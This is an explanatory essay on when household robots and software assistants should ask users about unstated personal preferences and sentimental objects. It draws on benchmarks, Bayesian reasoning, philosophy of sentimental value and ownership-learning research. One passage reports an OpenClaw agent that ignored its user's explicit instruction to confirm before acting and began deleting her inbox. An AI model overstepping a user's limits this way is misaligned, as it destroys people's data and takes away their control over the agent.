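# When an AI assistant should ask first: learning which personal preferences need a question

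## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

People who give a task to a household robot or a software assistant leave most of what they want unsaid. The assistant can fill many of the gaps by guessing what most people would want, such as clean dishes in the cupboard and food scraps in the bin. This fails for a person's idiosyncratic preferences, which nobody could predict from what people in general want. Researchers in robotics, decision theory and human–computer interaction study how a system can recognise that it may be facing such a preference, and whether asking is worth the interruption.

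Suppose a user tells her robot to clear the kitchen and goes into the next room to work. Six matching dirty white mugs stand on the counter, and a brown one with a chipped rim stands on the windowsill. The brown mug belonged to her grandmother, but the robot's camera shows only its colour, the chip and the dried tea at the bottom. A helpful stranger might well throw away a chipped mug, and in most kitchens that would be fine.

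The example is close to commercial reality. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting humanoid robots can clean houses as a service. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids from the robot maker Figure completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as tidying living rooms and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. A trial counted as a success when the robot finished the whole task, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the residents would have wanted every object moved. One solution is to give the robot the missing knowledge beforehand. The room-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a written household memory that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. The robot in the kitchen has no such file because the user has never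 written one.

### Act, ask or leave alone

For each mug, the robot can act (wash it and put it away, or bin it), ask the user, or leave it alone without asking. Acting is plainly right for the white mugs. Binning the chipped one risks a loss that no replacement would make up for, while asking takes a moment of the user's attention and leaving it alone keeps the windowsill slightly cluttered.

If a robot is unsure about a single mug, leaving it alone is safe and leaves almost no work undone. But almost anything in a kitchen could matter to somebody, so a robot that left alone everything it had any doubt about would get little done.

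Fixed rules about asking do badly as well. A robot that never asks will handle the six white mugs correctly but destroy the one that mattered, while one that always asks will put forty questions about forty objects to a user who would rather clear the kitchen herself. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested both extremes in a text simulation of a home, where a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, prepares breakfast for simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and five or six of them apply to any given breakfast. When the model never asked, it satisfied 28.6% of the preferences that applied. When it had to ask before every action, it satisfied 50.8% but asked about 22 questions per breakfast, or roughly four for each preference that applied. Some of these questions were about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium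 heat.

Even with the full list of preferences, the same model reached only 65.5%, so part of the shortfall came from cooking mistakes rather than missing knowledge. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Llama 3.1 is an old model and language models played the users. Even with better models, though, people would probably find 22 questions about breakfast too many.

Newer models still struggle to pick the right question. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models as agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for simulated users, who phrase each request in their own way and often leave things out. The agents asked 609 questions, and only 24% of them concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Li and colleagues then forced one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before it acted. Its average completion score on these requests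 fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that change something on a website, with the full original instruction, forcing the model to ask lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user replied with constraints that the instruction did not contain. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since an agent that obeys a new constraint can lose marks against the original instruction.

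Asking questions could also have improved the results of that test only to a limited extent. Among the cases where a user's own wording scored below the original instruction, only 17.1% lost points solely on things the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent tried to act on what the user had mentioned but got it wrong, and asking another question does little to prevent such errors.

### Ambiguous instructions and unstated preferences

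Much of the work on robots that ask questions concerns ambiguous instructions. In *AmbiK*, a collection of kitchen instructions for testing robots, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. In one example, a robot told to pour coffee into "a mug" can see both a ceramic mug and a glass mug, so it should ask which one to use.

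The robot understood "Clear the kitchen" as the user meant it, so it does not need to ask what she meant, as it would with an ambiguous instruction. With the chipped mug, it needs to ask whether she has an unstated preference, something she cares about but did not mention. Patel and colleagues define this as a constraint on the task that the stated goal does not capture and that the agent does not know in advance.

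The distinction matters in practice because ambiguity leaves signs that a system can look for. If an instruction mentions a "mug" and two mugs are in view, the system can tell that something is missing. The home-robot prompt in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) relies on such signs. It instructs a language model to ask when a request contains an ambiguous reference, such as "that drink" when several drinks are present, or a word of taste or ownership, such as "favorite" or "my". The user's request, "clear the kitchen", contains neither. The prompt also covers tasks that are unclear or incomplete, but most people would consider this request clear and complete.

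The definition in *AmbiK* technically covers the chipped mug, since the robot could bin it or keep it, and binning it would be a serious mistake. But the definition helps only if the robot identifies both options. A robot that classifies the mug as broken crockery will find only one sensible action and bin it without asking.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told "put my cup back". It recognises all the cups on the table but cannot tell which one the user means or where it belongs. The word "my" shows that the robot needs knowledge specific to this user and this cup. Such knowledge is about an instance (this cup) rather than a category (cups in general), and the robot cannot infer it from the cup's appearance.

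Ivanova and colleagues argue that users are responsible for stating at least some of their preferences. In their example, a robot making a salad should not ask whether to wash the vegetables, and a person who prefers them unwashed has to say so. They appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers supply the information the listener needs. The argument is good for preferences that the speaker has in mind and knows are unusual, but much weaker for the mug. The user was thinking about the dirty counter, and listing everything she would hate to lose would take longer than clearing the kitchen. Hu and colleagues add that users cannot easily tell what a robot has yet to learn, so they do not know which of their habits need explaining.

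### The same problem in files and email

A software agent that tidies files has the same three options. Suppose a user asks it to free up space on her laptop, and it finds 300 near-identical screenshots and one blurred, badly lit photograph of a woman in a kitchen. The photograph is the worst image on the disk by any general standard, but it is the only picture of the user's grandmother in that kitchen.

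Two real accidents resemble this case but had other causes. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes how Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's computer, and it deleted 15 years of family photographs, which he later recovered from a backup. According to the news site dev.ua, the agent had first asked for permission to delete temporary office files. It deleted the photographs because a faulty script treated their folder as empty, not because it had judged them unimportant, so a better model of the family's preferences would not have saved them. Fortune (2026) covered the other case, in which an OpenClaw agent broke an explicit instruction from its user, Summer Yue of Meta, to confirm before acting, and began deleting her inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her account of running to her computer to stop it.

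*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to the problem of the mug. It tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone-assistant scenarios with requirements that users expect but never state. For instance, a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" expects the agent to keep active projects and files without backups. The designers selected the scenarios for difficulty, and the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. However, the agents could not ask questions, and reviewers removed requirements that reflected one author's quirks. Because people share the remaining requirements, a careful enough agent could in principle guess them all, whereas the robot could not work out the fact about the grandmother however careful it was.

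### Beliefs, rewards and policies

The methods for handling such cases use a few ideas from probability and decision theory, which the kitchen example illustrates with invented numbers.

A system's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to its user's possible preferences. For the chipped mug, there might be just two possibilities: she treasures it, or she would not miss it. If one mug in twenty is treasured, a robot that knows nothing else should start with a 5% probability that she treasures this one.

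*Bayes' rule* is the arithmetic for changing a belief when evidence arrives. The robot notices that the mug stands apart from the others. Say that 60% of treasured mugs stand apart, and 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 mugs, 50 are treasured, and 30 of those stand apart; 950 are ordinary, and 95 of those stand apart. So 30 of the 125 mugs that stand apart are treasured, or 24%. In symbols:

P(treasured | apart) = P(apart | treasured) × P(treasured) / P(apart) = 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.24

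The probability has risen almost fivefold, and the mug is still three times as likely to be ordinary.

How the robot should act on that 24% depends on what is at stake. A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the user wants them. It uses *features*, which are describable aspects of the situation, such as whether the windowsill is clear or whether the chipped mug is gone from the house. In the simplest version, each feature has a weight and the score is the weighted sum. This user's weights might be +1 for a clear windowsill and −100 for the loss of the mug. A neighbour who doesn't care about his identical mug would have a weight of 0 for losing it. Nobody gives the robot these weights, so its belief is about what the user's weights are.

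The choice of features limits what a system can learn. If the robot describes the windowsill only by the number of mugs on it, replacing the grandmother's mug with a new one doesn't change the description, and no answer from the user could change the score.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Binning the mug always gains 1 point but loses 100 if she treasures it. With a 24% probability that she does, the expected value of binning it is 1 − 0.24 × 100 = −23. Leaving it alone scores 0, so the robot should choose that over binning it, even though the mug is probably ordinary. With these scores, binning breaks even only when the probability that she treasures the mug drops to 1%.

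A *policy* is a rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. "Wash what is dirty, bin what is broken, stop when every surface is clear" is a policy, and following it means losing the mug. In Patel and colleagues' set-up, the policy's inputs are the goal, the agent's past actions and observations, and the user's replies. Asking the user a question is one of the available actions, like opening a cupboard.

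Many current assistants are *language-model agents*, in which a language model runs in a loop with a set of tools. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a robot. The model reads the current state of the room and picks one tool (navigation, grasping or a message to the user). The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model picks no tool, which ends the task. In the kitchen, the camera might return "chipped mug, windowsill", and the model's next output might be a grasp or a question. The loop doesn't require an explicit 24% or −100. The model's behaviour implies some trade-off between asking and acting, but the trade-off can't be observed directly. Some researchers therefore add a separate measure of uncertainty, and others train the model to ask better questions.

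### Two questions about every object

Some of the things an assistant doesn't know are not worth asking about. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The user doesn't specify what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table matters much more than the food, but an assistant that considered only how little it knew would have no reason to prefer one question to the other.

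The robot has to estimate how likely the mug is to be special to this person and then decide whether to ask, which does not depend on that likelihood alone. The robot may be 90% sure that the framed photograph on the kitchen wall is precious and still have no reason to ask, because it can clear the kitchen without touching the photograph. It may think there is only a 2% chance that a bundle of old envelopes is precious and still do well to ask before shredding them. The likelihood depends on what makes things special to people and on what a robot can observe of it. Whether to ask also depends on the actions open to the robot, the damage each would do if the belief is wrong, and the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from deciding after an answer instead of before it.

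## What makes an object or habit special to one person

Before the robot's designers can estimate how likely the chipped mug is to be special, they have to decide what "special" means. It can mean that a preference is hard to predict or that an object matters a great deal to someone, and either can be true without the other.

An *idiosyncratic preference* is one that nobody could predict from what most people want. It doesn't have to be rare. Many people keep their mugs to the left of the sink and many keep them to the right, so an assistant can't infer a particular user's habit from facts about people in general. A *specially valued object* is a particular thing whose loss or change would matter to its owner far more than its kind or price suggests. A cheap gold-plated ring meets this definition if it is the owner's wedding ring, but her wish to keep it is not idiosyncratic, because any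 stranger who saw it on her finger would guess it. The chipped mug meets both definitions, because a stranger would not guess that it matters so much to its owner.

### Four kinds of personal preference

Hu and colleagues use the term "personalized object knowledge" for several kinds of facts. Drawing on earlier work, they include who owns an object and how others may handle it, its emotional value and special function for the user, where it belongs, and how it figures in a routine. Grouping these facts together suits a robot that has to fetch the right cup, but is less suitable for one that throws things away, because mistakes about different facts have different consequences. One way to separate the facts is to imagine that the object is gone and ask whether another of the same kind could replace it.

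A preference about where things go applies to a category of objects, so it still holds when one of them is lost. If a user hangs her mugs on hooks above the kettle, a replacement mug can go on the same hook. If a robot puts it in the wrong place, she can move it in a few seconds. The tidying robot TidyBot learns preferences of this kind from a few examples.

*Ownership and permission* are separate from attachment. A robot should not throw away a shabby umbrella that a friend has left by the kitchen door, even though the friend is probably not attached to it. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, writes that if someone stole his umbrella, he would want just a replacement and would regret nothing apart from the inconvenience. A replacement would therefore make up for the loss, but the robot would still need permission to throw the umbrella away. Using an object also doesn't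 establish who owns it. A child at a computer may have borrowed it from a parent, which is one reason inferring ownership is a research problem of its own.

An object can also have *a role in a routine*. For example, a user might drink her morning coffee from a tall blue mug because it is the only one that catches the drips from her machine. Another mug would do if it also caught the drips, which matching the price and colour would not guarantee. With habits, there may be no object to replace. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024), one participant liked watering the house plants but was usually too busy. The robot should water them on weekdays but remind the participant to do it at weekends, because even if it watered them perfectly on a Saturday, it would take away the part the participant enjoyed.

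*Attachment to the thing itself* is the only kind of preference that no replacement can satisfy. One object can involve all four kinds at once. The chipped mug has its place on the windowsill, it belongs to the user, and the dried tea suggests that she drinks from it. A robot could learn all of that and still not know whether she would mind having the mug replaced.

### Why a replacement fails

The philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career. In a passage that Matthes quotes, Cohen writes, "I want my eraser, with its history," and says he would hate to lose it even if he could have another with the same off-round shape and dingy colour.

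Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. In *personal valuing*, someone values a thing because of its special relation to her. In *particular valuing*, she values it as the particular valuable thing that it is, regardless of its relation to her. Cohen thinks, for example, that there is a reason not to destroy a five-minute-old painting even if its pigment would make a better one. A robot could act on that reason without knowing anything about the household, since outsiders can recognise a good painting. The eraser is a case of personal valuing, and an outsider has no evidence that it is special to its owner.

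Matthes doubts that being valuable in itself makes a thing irreplaceable. If a child steals a bunch of wild flowers you have just picked, you can pick another from the same field and lose nothing. On his account, an object is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. An object's history can make it irreplaceable only if it is the kind of history that matters, because everything has a unique history, including each of the six white mugs.

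In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) says that a thing has sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain relations it stands in. It may have belonged to, come from, gone to or been used by a family member, friend or romantic partner (animals count too), or its owner may have used or acquired it during a significant experience. Fletcher concedes that this doesn't explain why such relations create value in some cases and not in others. A robot that learned that a mug came from the user's grandmother therefore still couldn't be sure the user was attached to it, since people don't become attached to everything their grandmothers give them.

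Fletcher thinks keepsakes are more than tools for producing pleasant memories. If they were only that, a good photograph of the mug might serve as well. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, but he points to how people behave. They refuse to swap a keepsake for something that produces more of the same pleasure. They may accept a good enough offer, but they can still reasonably regret what they gave up, which would make no sense if they had merely traded less of something for more of it. Some keepsakes, such as the belongings of a dead spouse, make their owners unhappier on balance, and people cherish them anyway.

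The evidence for this behaviour is strong enough for the robot's purposes, whether or not one accepts the theory behind it. The behaviour also shows that attachment has limits. Fletcher grants that a person would give up a beloved sweater for some benefit, so a large finite penalty, such as the −100 for the grandmother's mug, models attachment more faithfully than a rule that forbids the loss whatever the benefit.

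### Ownership, identity and the price of a mug

Psychologists use the term *psychological ownership* for the feeling that a thing is "mine", whether or not the person legally owns it. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and lists three sources of the feeling: control over the object, knowledge of it, and personal investment in it. Touching the object also strengthens the feeling, which comes in degrees. Psychological ownership differs from attachment, though the two are easy to confuse. A person may regard a laptop as entirely hers and be delighted to swap it for a newer one, or be deeply attached to a mug that belongs to her brother. A robot that watched who handles what would learn more about ownership than about attachment, because control and touch contribute to psychological ownership, while some people never touch the things they treasure most.

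The consumer researcher Russell Belk (1988) argues more broadly, in *Possessions and the Extended Self*, that possessions contribute greatly to people's identities and also reflect them. This helps explain why burglary victims mourn stolen things and speak of having lost a piece of their lives. It is less useful for deciding what to ask about, because almost any possession could be part of somebody's identity.

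Ownership alone also raises a thing's value to its owner, which is called the *endowment effect*. The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990), in which randomly chosen students received coffee mugs. These sellers stated the prices at which they would give up their mugs, and buyers without mugs stated the prices they would pay. Two of the experiments added choosers, who said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers both go home with either a mug or the money, so they face the same choice, except that sellers already have the mug.

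| Participants | Sellers (median) | Choosers (median) | Buyers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 students | $5.75 | no such group | $2.25 |
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

If ownership made no difference, the 59 students in the experiment should have traded 14 or 15 mugs, but they traded only six. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as economic theory predicts, so confusion about the rules cannot explain the result. The choosers' prices were much closer to the buyers' than to the sellers', which suggests that most of the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices came from reluctance to give up a mug rather than reluctance to spend money.

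The students in these experiments had owned their mugs for only minutes, so the mugs had almost no history. The experiments therefore show that people value what they own at two or three times what others would pay, even without a sentimental reason. They don't explain why somebody would grieve over a chipped mug. The typical seller would give hers up for about $6, the price of a comparable mug at the Cornell University bookstore, which is how people treat a thing they can replace.

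### Hard cases

Suppose the robot breaks the grandmother's mug and secretly puts an identical replica on the windowsill, chip included. The user never notices and stays content, but she wanted to keep her grandmother's mug and no longer has it. Attachment is a preference for a particular object, so neither a camera image nor the user's satisfaction would show that the robot had failed.

Sometimes one object can stand in for another. Matthes argues that if what matters about a set of teacups is that they belonged to a great-grandmother, each cup may be valuable in the same way. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, makes a similar point about losing one of Princess Diana's dresses in the course of acquiring another. Breaking a cup may still be harmful, however. Matthes gives the example of two Warhol prints from the same series. Even if either would do in place of the other,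 throwing one on a bonfire could still be very bad. So the replacement test identifies attachment to a single object, but it can miss things whose destruction would still hurt.

A napkin with a note on it would normally count as rubbish, and it has no monetary value. If the note is a plumber's phone number, the user needs only the information, so a photograph would serve her just as well. A photograph could not replace the napkin if her late husband wrote the note on the evening they met. Unlike the mug, the napkin gives the robot a visible reason to hesitate, because it has writing on it. But reading the note may not tell the robot which case it is dealing with, since her husband could have written down a phone number that evening too.

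People can dislike an heirloom for different reasons and still want to keep it. A woman may find a vase hideous but value who it came from. Matthes borrows a similar example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a woman values an ugly bracelet only because a friend gave it to her. Or the vase might make her sad, like the painful keepsakes that Fletcher describes. In both cases, a robot that correctly learned that she dislikes the vase and took it to a charity shop would be making a serious mistake.

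She may also not care about it, and philosophers disagree about whether she would then have a reason to keep it. Nebel contrasts Cohen's view that the value of an existing thing is itself a reason to preserve it with Samuel Scheffler's view that people have such a reason only for worthwhile things they do value. Fletcher adds that sentimental value can outlast the feelings that created it, as when a couple have parted and become indifferent to each other. A robot clearing a kitchen is better off with something close to Scheffler's view, because it needs to determine whether anybody would mind losing the vase, and the definition of a specially valued object depends on that. It has to consider the rest of the family as well as the owner, because the owner's sister may love the vase.

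Matthes imagines a hoarder who believes that everything he has ever handled deserves to be cherished. Matthes thinks the man is mistaken about value, because most of what he keeps is valuable in the same way, if it is valuable at all. Gaïa Vu Ngoc is more reluctant to correct people in *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025). She describes Jeanne, who keeps things because of a love that is disproportionate or for somebody who doesn't deserve it. If sentimental value required a fitting love, Jeanne's things would have none, however much they meant to her. Vu Ngoc finds this hard to accept and suspects that many people are somewhat like Jeanne.

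Whoever is right about value, a household robot has no right to settle the question by emptying Jeanne's boxes. Everything in them is specially valued under the definition used here, because she would mind losing it. This affects the robot's starting belief, since a guess that one mug in twenty is treasured may be reasonable for kitchens in general but far too low for hers.

### How much people differ about household tasks

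The plant-watering participant was one of five older adults, aged 65 to 85, whom Patel and Chernova interviewed about help from a mobile robot. Each person considered between 74 and 85 household tasks, 173 distinct tasks in all, and chose whether the robot should act now, act later, remind the user, or do nothing. One participant trusted the robot to follow a recipe and mix the batter for a birthday cake, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it alone.

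To measure how far the participants agreed, Patel and Chernova used *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that corrects agreement for luck. (The name comes from a different Cohen.) Two people who both choose "act now" most of the time will often match even if they have nothing in common. If p_o is the share of tasks on which they match, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

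A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. As an invented example, suppose two people each choose "act now" for 50% of tasks, "do nothing" for 30%, and each of the other two responses for 10%. By chance they would match on 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 36% of tasks. If they actually match on 51%, kappa is (0.51 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.23.

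That is the average Patel and Chernova found across the ten possible pairs of participants. It is low, but as the example shows, two people with that score can still give the same answer about half the time. The estimate is also rough. Participants could skip tasks and add their own, so each pair's figure can only be based on the tasks both of them considered, at most 85. Five people are too few for us to conclude much about older adults, let alone everybody else.

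Patel and Chernova also calculate that users who had to write out their preferences as rules would need 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios. This figure measures how irregular each person's preferences are from one task to the next, not how much people disagree with each other. Someone who wanted the robot to do everything would need only one rule, whereas at 76.5 per 100 the average rule covers about 1.3 scenarios.

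Part of this irregularity disappears once a system knows the reasons behind a person's answers. Patel and Chernova's system, TAACo, describes each task by abstract concepts, such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a chore is, and learns which of them matter to a given person. After 40 examples from that person, it predicted 71% of the remaining answers. The concept scores came from GPT-4, now an old model, and when the researchers corrected them using the person's own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. Much of what looked arbitrary therefore followed from ideas that the person could state but GPT-4 had applied differently, such as whether being particular about food extends to stirring cake batter.

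TAACo still missed some preferences. One participant didn't want the robot to touch the family pet, and TAACo missed this because its training examples included neither of the two pet-grooming tasks, and nothing the participant had said about cooking or laundry suggested it.

Kappa and the rule count both concern which chores people would hand to a robot, so they can't show how often a kitchen contains an object someone is attached to, like the chipped mug. They do give reason to doubt that one household's wishes are a safe guide to another's, even for routine chores like wiping a counter.

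### Why appearance, price and majority taste are weak guides

If Fletcher's definition is even roughly right, an object's appearance is weak evidence of its sentimental value. That value depends on the object's relations to people and events, and two objects can look identical but differ completely in those relations. Vu Ngoc notes that her grandmother's necklace would have no sentimental value for her if she had happened to find it in a shop. Appearance can even mislead, because the wear and damage that make an object seem worth throwing out can also come from decades of use.

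Price is a better guide to what matters to someone for some possessions than for others. Vu Ngoc describes research in which people imagine that their house is about to burn down and choose three things to save. Many choose money, papers or a computer. But about a third of the answers are sentimental items such as photographs, gifts and heirlooms, and their resale price has little to do with the choice. *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2008) quotes the philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis, who gives the examples of broken ivory combs and sea pebbles, which are no longer useful or never were. A high price can also mislead, since an expensive but insured television may be the easiest thing in the house to replace.

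Majority taste is the most useful of the three, because people agree about some categories. A robot that had never met the user could safely assume she wants to keep her family photographs. Vu Ngoc also observes that many sentimental objects are linked to people their owners love, so a robot could reasonably be more careful with anything that looks inherited or handmade.

A robot can't learn from majority taste that this chipped mug is special to its owner. Most people would consider a chipped mug rubbish, and they would nearly always be right. Surveying a thousand strangers would only make the robot more confident that this one is rubbish, because none of them knew the owner's grandmother.

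## Telling special from ordinary without asking

The robot has more evidence than those strangers, because the kitchen shows some of the chipped mug's history. The mug sits alone on the windowsill, someone drinks from it, and its owner has kept it despite the chip. Researchers have built systems that learn from two kinds of such evidence: the state of a home at one moment, and a record of what people do in it.

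### What an unbroken vase reveals

People arrange their homes to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of a home is evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea. In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door would take the shortest route and break the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has presumably been avoiding it.

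The algorithm reasons from the room back to Alice's preferences:

1. It starts with a guess at Alice's reward function, in the form of weights on features such as the number of broken vases and whether she is standing on carpet.
2. It considers everything Alice could have done before the robot arrived and calculates how probable each course of action would be if she had those weights. The model assumes that she nearly always takes the better action when much depends on it, and acts almost at random when little does.
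3. It adds up the probabilities of all the courses of action that would have left the room as the robot finds it.
4. It adjusts the weights to make that total larger, and repeats the calculation.
5. It adds the resulting weights to those in the robot's instructions, and the robot plans with the sum.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the weights θ that maximise p(s₀ | θ), where s₀ is the room as the robot finds it.

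The evidence that Alice cares about the vase comes from her crossing the room repeatedly without breaking it. To use invented numbers, suppose she would knock it over on half of her trips if she didn't care about it, and on 1% if she did. After one trip, an intact vase is only about twice as likely if she cares (99% against 50%). After ten trips, it is more than 900 times as likely (90% against 0.1%). The carpet provides no such evidence about whether Alice likes walking on it, because it looks the same either way.

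Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simpler rules in small simulated rooms. The first only follows the instruction, the second also penalises any difference from the room's original state, and the third instead penalises changes that make other states of the room harder to reach.

| Room | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
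|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest route | fails | works | works | works |
| Moving toy train that can break | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples to pick, no instruction given | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the instruction | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase far from Alice's own route | fails | works | works | fails |

In the toy-train room, the penalty for any change led the robot to break the train immediately, because that kept the train in the same place.

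The failure with the distant vase matters most for a household. Alice had never gone near that vase, so it would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The algorithm therefore gave it a weight close to zero, and the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the robot left the vase intact, because it had to consider routes from everywhere in the room and some of them ran through the vase.

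The same reasoning applies to the chipped mug. If the broken edge is stained and worn smooth, the chip is old, and the user has probably passed up a chance to throw the mug away every time she cleaned the kitchen. The chip, which might make a stranger think the mug is worthless, is then evidence that it is special. A chipped mug at the back of a high cupboard is more like the distant vase, because she may have forgotten it.

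This method can go wrong when the robot has to clear a kitchen, however, because the six dirty white mugs are also part of the state in which it finds the room. An algorithm that treats that state as Alice's choice could infer that she likes dirty mugs on the counter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Shah and colleagues recognise that the inferred preferences will usually favour leaving things as they are, while the instruction requires a change. They balance the two with an adjustable weight, and suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her.

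Their algorithm also needed a hand-written list of features and a complete model of how the room works, and it had to consider every possible past. Lindner and colleagues used neural networks to learn the features and to simulate backwards in time from what the robot observes. Given a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their system could infer how the cheetah had got into that position and imitate the skill. They tested it on simulated bodies rather than homes, so whether a robot could learn this way from a real kitchen remains open.

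### Effort as a clue

The effort somebody put into an object can suggest that they care about it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Somebody must have built it, and nobody would have made that effort without caring about it. A glued handle on a cheap mug supports a similar inference, because the repair probably took more time than a new mug is worth. Framing something or giving it its own shelf also takes effort, though less.

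Effort helps separate things people choose to keep from things that simply accumulate, a distinction Kirk and Sellen draw in *On human remains* from their field research in family homes. Both kinds survive for years, so survival alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

A robot could also protect the mug without learning anything about its owner. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer put flowers in it. But their method treats all possible future goals as equally likely, so it would give the robot as much reason to protect the white mugs as the brown one.

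### How much the windowsill is worth

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the brown mug, can also show which mugs are safe to treat as ordinary. The numbers here are again illustrative, and they start from a lower probability than before. Suppose that 2% of mugs are special to somebody, that a special mug has a 0.5 probability of standing apart on a windowsill, and that an ordinary mug has a 0.05 probability of doing so. Then

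P(special | apart) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.01 / 0.059 ≈ 17%

Now take one of the white mugs. Suppose that a special mug has a 0.01 probability of belonging to a matched set, and an ordinary one has a 0.5 probability. Then

P(special | set) = (0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.0002 / 0.4902 ≈ 0.04%

With the scores used earlier, binning a mug breaks even when there is a 1% chance that it is special. A robot that knew only the 2% starting figure should therefore not bin any mug, even a chipped one. Learning that a mug belongs to a matched set lowers that chance well below 1%, so the robot could safely bin a white mug if it broke. Observation helps most with the ordinary mugs, because it lets the robot continue its work.

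The 17% is much less certain, because it depends on how often ordinary mugs end up on windowsills. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes four reasons why people put things where they do: the thing fits well in the space, is within easy reach, sits with other things used for the same task, or is where people would expect to find it. None of these involves attachment. The user may keep the mug on the windowsill because she waters the plants with it. If 20% of ordinary mugs were kept apart for reasons like this, instead of 5%, the probability that this one is special would fall from 17% to about 5%.

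More clues can help. If visible repairs were ten times as common on special mugs as on ordinary ones, a glued handle would raise the 17% chance to about 67%. This assumes the clues are independent, meaning that within each group, special or ordinary, repaired mugs are no more likely than others to stand apart. Some clues clearly overlap. A mug that matches nothing else in the kitchen has no set to stand with, so a robot that treated "matches nothing" and "stands apart" as separate evidence would largely be counting the same fact twice.

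### Learning who owns what

Robots can also learn who owns an object partly from who handles it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, gave a Baxter robot a list of ownership probabilities for each object and a set of rules, such as a ban on throwing away anything that somebody owns. The robot predicted an object's owner from its position, its colour and the last time each person had touched it. If someone told the robot not to throw an object away, and the only applicable rule concerned owned objects, it used Bayes' rule to raise the probability that the object had an owner.

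Tan and colleagues tested the predictions on 20 simulated blocks, of which three people owned five each and nobody owned the other five. After learning the owners of half the blocks, the system predicted ownership of the rest with 90% accuracy. If the score counts each pairing of a person and a block, always answering "not hers" would be right 75% of the time, which makes the result less impressive. The simulation also made the task easier by placing each person's blocks together and having owners touch their own blocks 100 times as often as other people. The test shows that the system can use such patterns, but real households may be less orderly.

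In another test, the system had to throw away every block except those the rules protected, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that assumed it could throw away anything. In a home, some of those mistakes would mean throwing away someone's belongings.

*An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots* later combined automatic detection of people handling objects with corrections from users. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, do without the corrections. Their robot, a four-legged Spot, patrols a building and records who did what with which object, where and when. When somebody asks for "Simba's mug", a language model searches these records and classifies the mug as belonging to one person, shared, or of unknown ownership. Drinking from a mug is treated as stronger evidence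 of ownership than holding it, and being near it as weak evidence. Repeated use by the same person strengthens the evidence.

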